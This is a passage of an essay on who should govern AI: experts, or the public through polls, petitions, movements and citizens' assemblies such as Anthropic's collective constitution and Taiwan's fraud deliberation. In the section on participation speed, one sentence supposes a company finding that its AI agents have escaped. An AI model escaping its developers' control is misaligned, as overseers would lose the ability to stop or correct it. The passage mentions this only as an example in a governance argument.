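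One of Estlund's examples gives more support to expert authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over him whether or not he consents. Experts might have similar authority for a short time during an AI disaster. But the passenger can see the wreckage and knows what flight attendants do, whereas the public in the hard case sees no emergency and hasn't agreed on whom to obey in one.

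A better solution is for the public to give experts a limited power in advance. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already popular in Europe, but Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. Her refusals prevented thousands of severe birth defects, which she hadn't foreseen and which doctors in Germany linked to the drug in late 1961. Hardly any Americans knew there was a danger, but Kelsey was entitled to block the drug because a 1938 law required companies to show that new medicines were safe, and Congress could have changed that law at any time.

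No federal law gives anyone the same power over AI models. If Americans wanted to create it, they might prefer to give it to academics. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which Americans trusted university researchers more than any other group to develop and manage AI, though trust was low to moderate for every institution. Facebook came last, but the survey took place soon after a scandal over its users' data.

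### What experts and the public think

Opinion polls show the reverse of the hard case, because the American public is more worried about AI than the experts are. The best comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults on 12–18 August 2024 and, the same year, 1,013 experts whom it found through AI conferences. It asked both groups whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. eWeek reported the experts' answers, and Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the public's answers for each year.

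| Who answered | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2024 | 47% | 15% |
| Public, 2021 | 18% | 37% |
| Public, 2022 | 15% | 38% |
| Public, 2023 | 10% | 52% |
| Public, 2024 | 11% | 51% |
| Public, 2025 | 10% | 50% |
| Public, 2026 | 9% | 52% |

Concern jumped after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the latest rise, from 50% to 52%, may be due to chance.

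Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In the 2024 surveys, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the news site Infobae. For AI's effect on jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*. Among the experts, men were far more optimistic than women. Men and women who speak at the same conferences presumably know about the same amount, so this gap looks like the kind of hidden bias that worries Estlund.

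A council chosen at random from Pew's experts would therefore probably be less cautious than the public. This is awkward for researchers who fear a catastrophe and want experts to have more power, since many of those experts would disagree with them. However, both experts and the public want more control over how AI affects their own lives and worry that regulation won't go far enough.

These polls aren't a vote on AI policy. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) warns that answers vary with a survey's wording, and finds that most people seem optimistic about AI's overall effect even though many fear for their jobs. Opinion also varies between countries. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic and the most trusting of their governments to regulate AI. The Decoder reports that only 31% of Americans trust theirs to do so, the lowest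 share in any country surveyed. Even if Americans agreed to a risk, they couldn't consent to it for people in other countries.

According to Smith, the AI100 panel concluded in November 2026 that AI is changing billions of lives but that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. People have a say as customers, but only in choosing among products that already exist. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, which draws on a February 2026 Pew survey. But people who never use AI may also lose their jobs or suffer from an attack. The panel wants societies to treat the course of AI as a collective decision. Infobae expects companies to take up this recommendation less than any other.

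### Public support as a source of power

Experts with public support can achieve things they couldn't achieve alone. After the warnings about CFCs, for example, Americans bought far fewer spray cans even before the government's ban. Voters also rejected AI data centres in ballot measures in November 2026, although they may have been thinking about electricity and water rather than superintelligence.

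Many people support regulating AI, but few act on it. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, which had 11,418 participants in late 2024, 64% of the control group wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed when they received a link to a real one. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same share of the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That estimate is probably too high, because most people never take a long survey on AI that ends with a link to a petition.

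Before asking about petitions, the researchers showed some participants an invented political statement. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But no statement made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about three points.

AI100 cites an experiment that suggests warnings about jobs can discourage political participation. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) showed 1,202 people in Britain a description of AI either replacing jobs or creating them, then repeated the experiment with 1,200 Americans. Those who read that AI replaces jobs had less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The experiment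 measured what people said they were willing to do, so it doesn't establish Infobae's claim that they participate less. It also compared the two descriptions with each other, so part of the difference may come from the job-creation description raising trust and willingness to engage.

A campaign based on fear of unemployment might therefore persuade many people without getting them to act. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI and its effect on work. This seems sensible, but its experiments compared only the two job scenarios, so they don't show whether that message would work.

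### Whether the AI safety movement needs ordinary citizens

People who worry about catastrophic risks have mostly tried to influence companies and officials directly. They have good reasons to seek wider support. Employees will lose bargaining power as AI does more of the research, and advisers can lose their access to government after one election. A new president would find it harder to drop a policy that voters care about. Ordinary members could also bring skills and experience that the movement lacks. One reader, commenting on a Transformer article about who is missing from AI safety, described capable outsiders who take the courses and volunteer, and then find an insular culture when someone finally hires them.

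Other readers feared that a mass movement would change the cause. One warned that AI safety could become a left-wing issue, which would make it useless for persuading a Republican administration. Another objected that unemployment is a problem for AI governance rather than safety, so recruiting people who have lost their jobs would mix up two campaigns.

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s shows that both sides have a point. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and in June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. No group of strategists could have put that much pressure on President Reagan, who softened his language about nuclear war. But the movement's slogan did not distinguish, as strategists did, between weapons that make a first strike more tempting and those that make it less so. In May 1983,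 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze and later voted to release money for a new missile.

A mass movement is probably best at winning support for a simple demand, such as making companies test their models, while experts work out the tests. The movement still needs someone to turn its demand into law. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that large majorities of Californians supported protecting both whistleblowers and workers whose jobs are at risk, but California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and not those workers.

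### Two attempts to involve the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. The participants were roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic's staff then removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and turned those with broad support into principles.

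The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, but emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models scored equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias on nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

Anthropic never released the public's model, but in 2024 it added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this exercise as the source. The participants therefore had a small influence on the properties of a real product. They had no influence on how fast Anthropic built AI or who got access to it, because nobody asked them about either. The exercise also left out the most controversial questions by keeping only statements with broad support, and the company decided what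 to do with the answers.

Taiwan's government asked participants a more important question. In March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random phone numbers asking for help with online fraud, which by then included advertisements with AI-generated videos of celebrities. It selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They spent a day discussing proposals in online groups of about ten, and strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to do this and can make them pay victims if they break the rules.

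The government would probably have acted against fraud anyway, since almost everyone was tired of it. The assembly more likely influenced the law's content and made it harder for platforms to claim that the law threatened free speech. A proposal to slow AI down would face more opposition, and a Taiwanese law wouldn't bind developers in California.

### Whether participation is too slow

The usual objection to public participation is that AI moves too fast for it, which is true in emergencies. When a company discovers that its agents have escaped, it has to stop them within hours, before any assembly could meet.

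It is less true of rules. Taiwan went from text messages to a law in about four months. The discussion took a day, and most of the time went on organising it and passing the law. California needed about nine months for SB 53, and Ireland took 18 months from its citizens' assembly's first meeting on abortion in November 2016 to the referendum in May 2018. Open-weight models take about four months to match a new capability, so an assembly that starts when a model appears will usually be too late to decide who gets that capability. It could instead decide in advance which test results should delay a release, and leave experts to run the tests.

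Using AI to run the discussions might save time and let far more people take part, but it could put off the people whose views are most needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,850 Germans, who expected discussions that used AI to be of lower quality than ones run by people and were less willing to join them. Their willingness depended on their attitudes to AI. If the people who distrust AI stay away, an assembly will seem more favourable to AI than the public is.

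The reply also treats the pace of AI as fixed, although the public might want to decide it. The Next Web reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. That would be long enough for a one-day assembly like Taiwan's to consider extending the wait, if a government had already recruited the participants.
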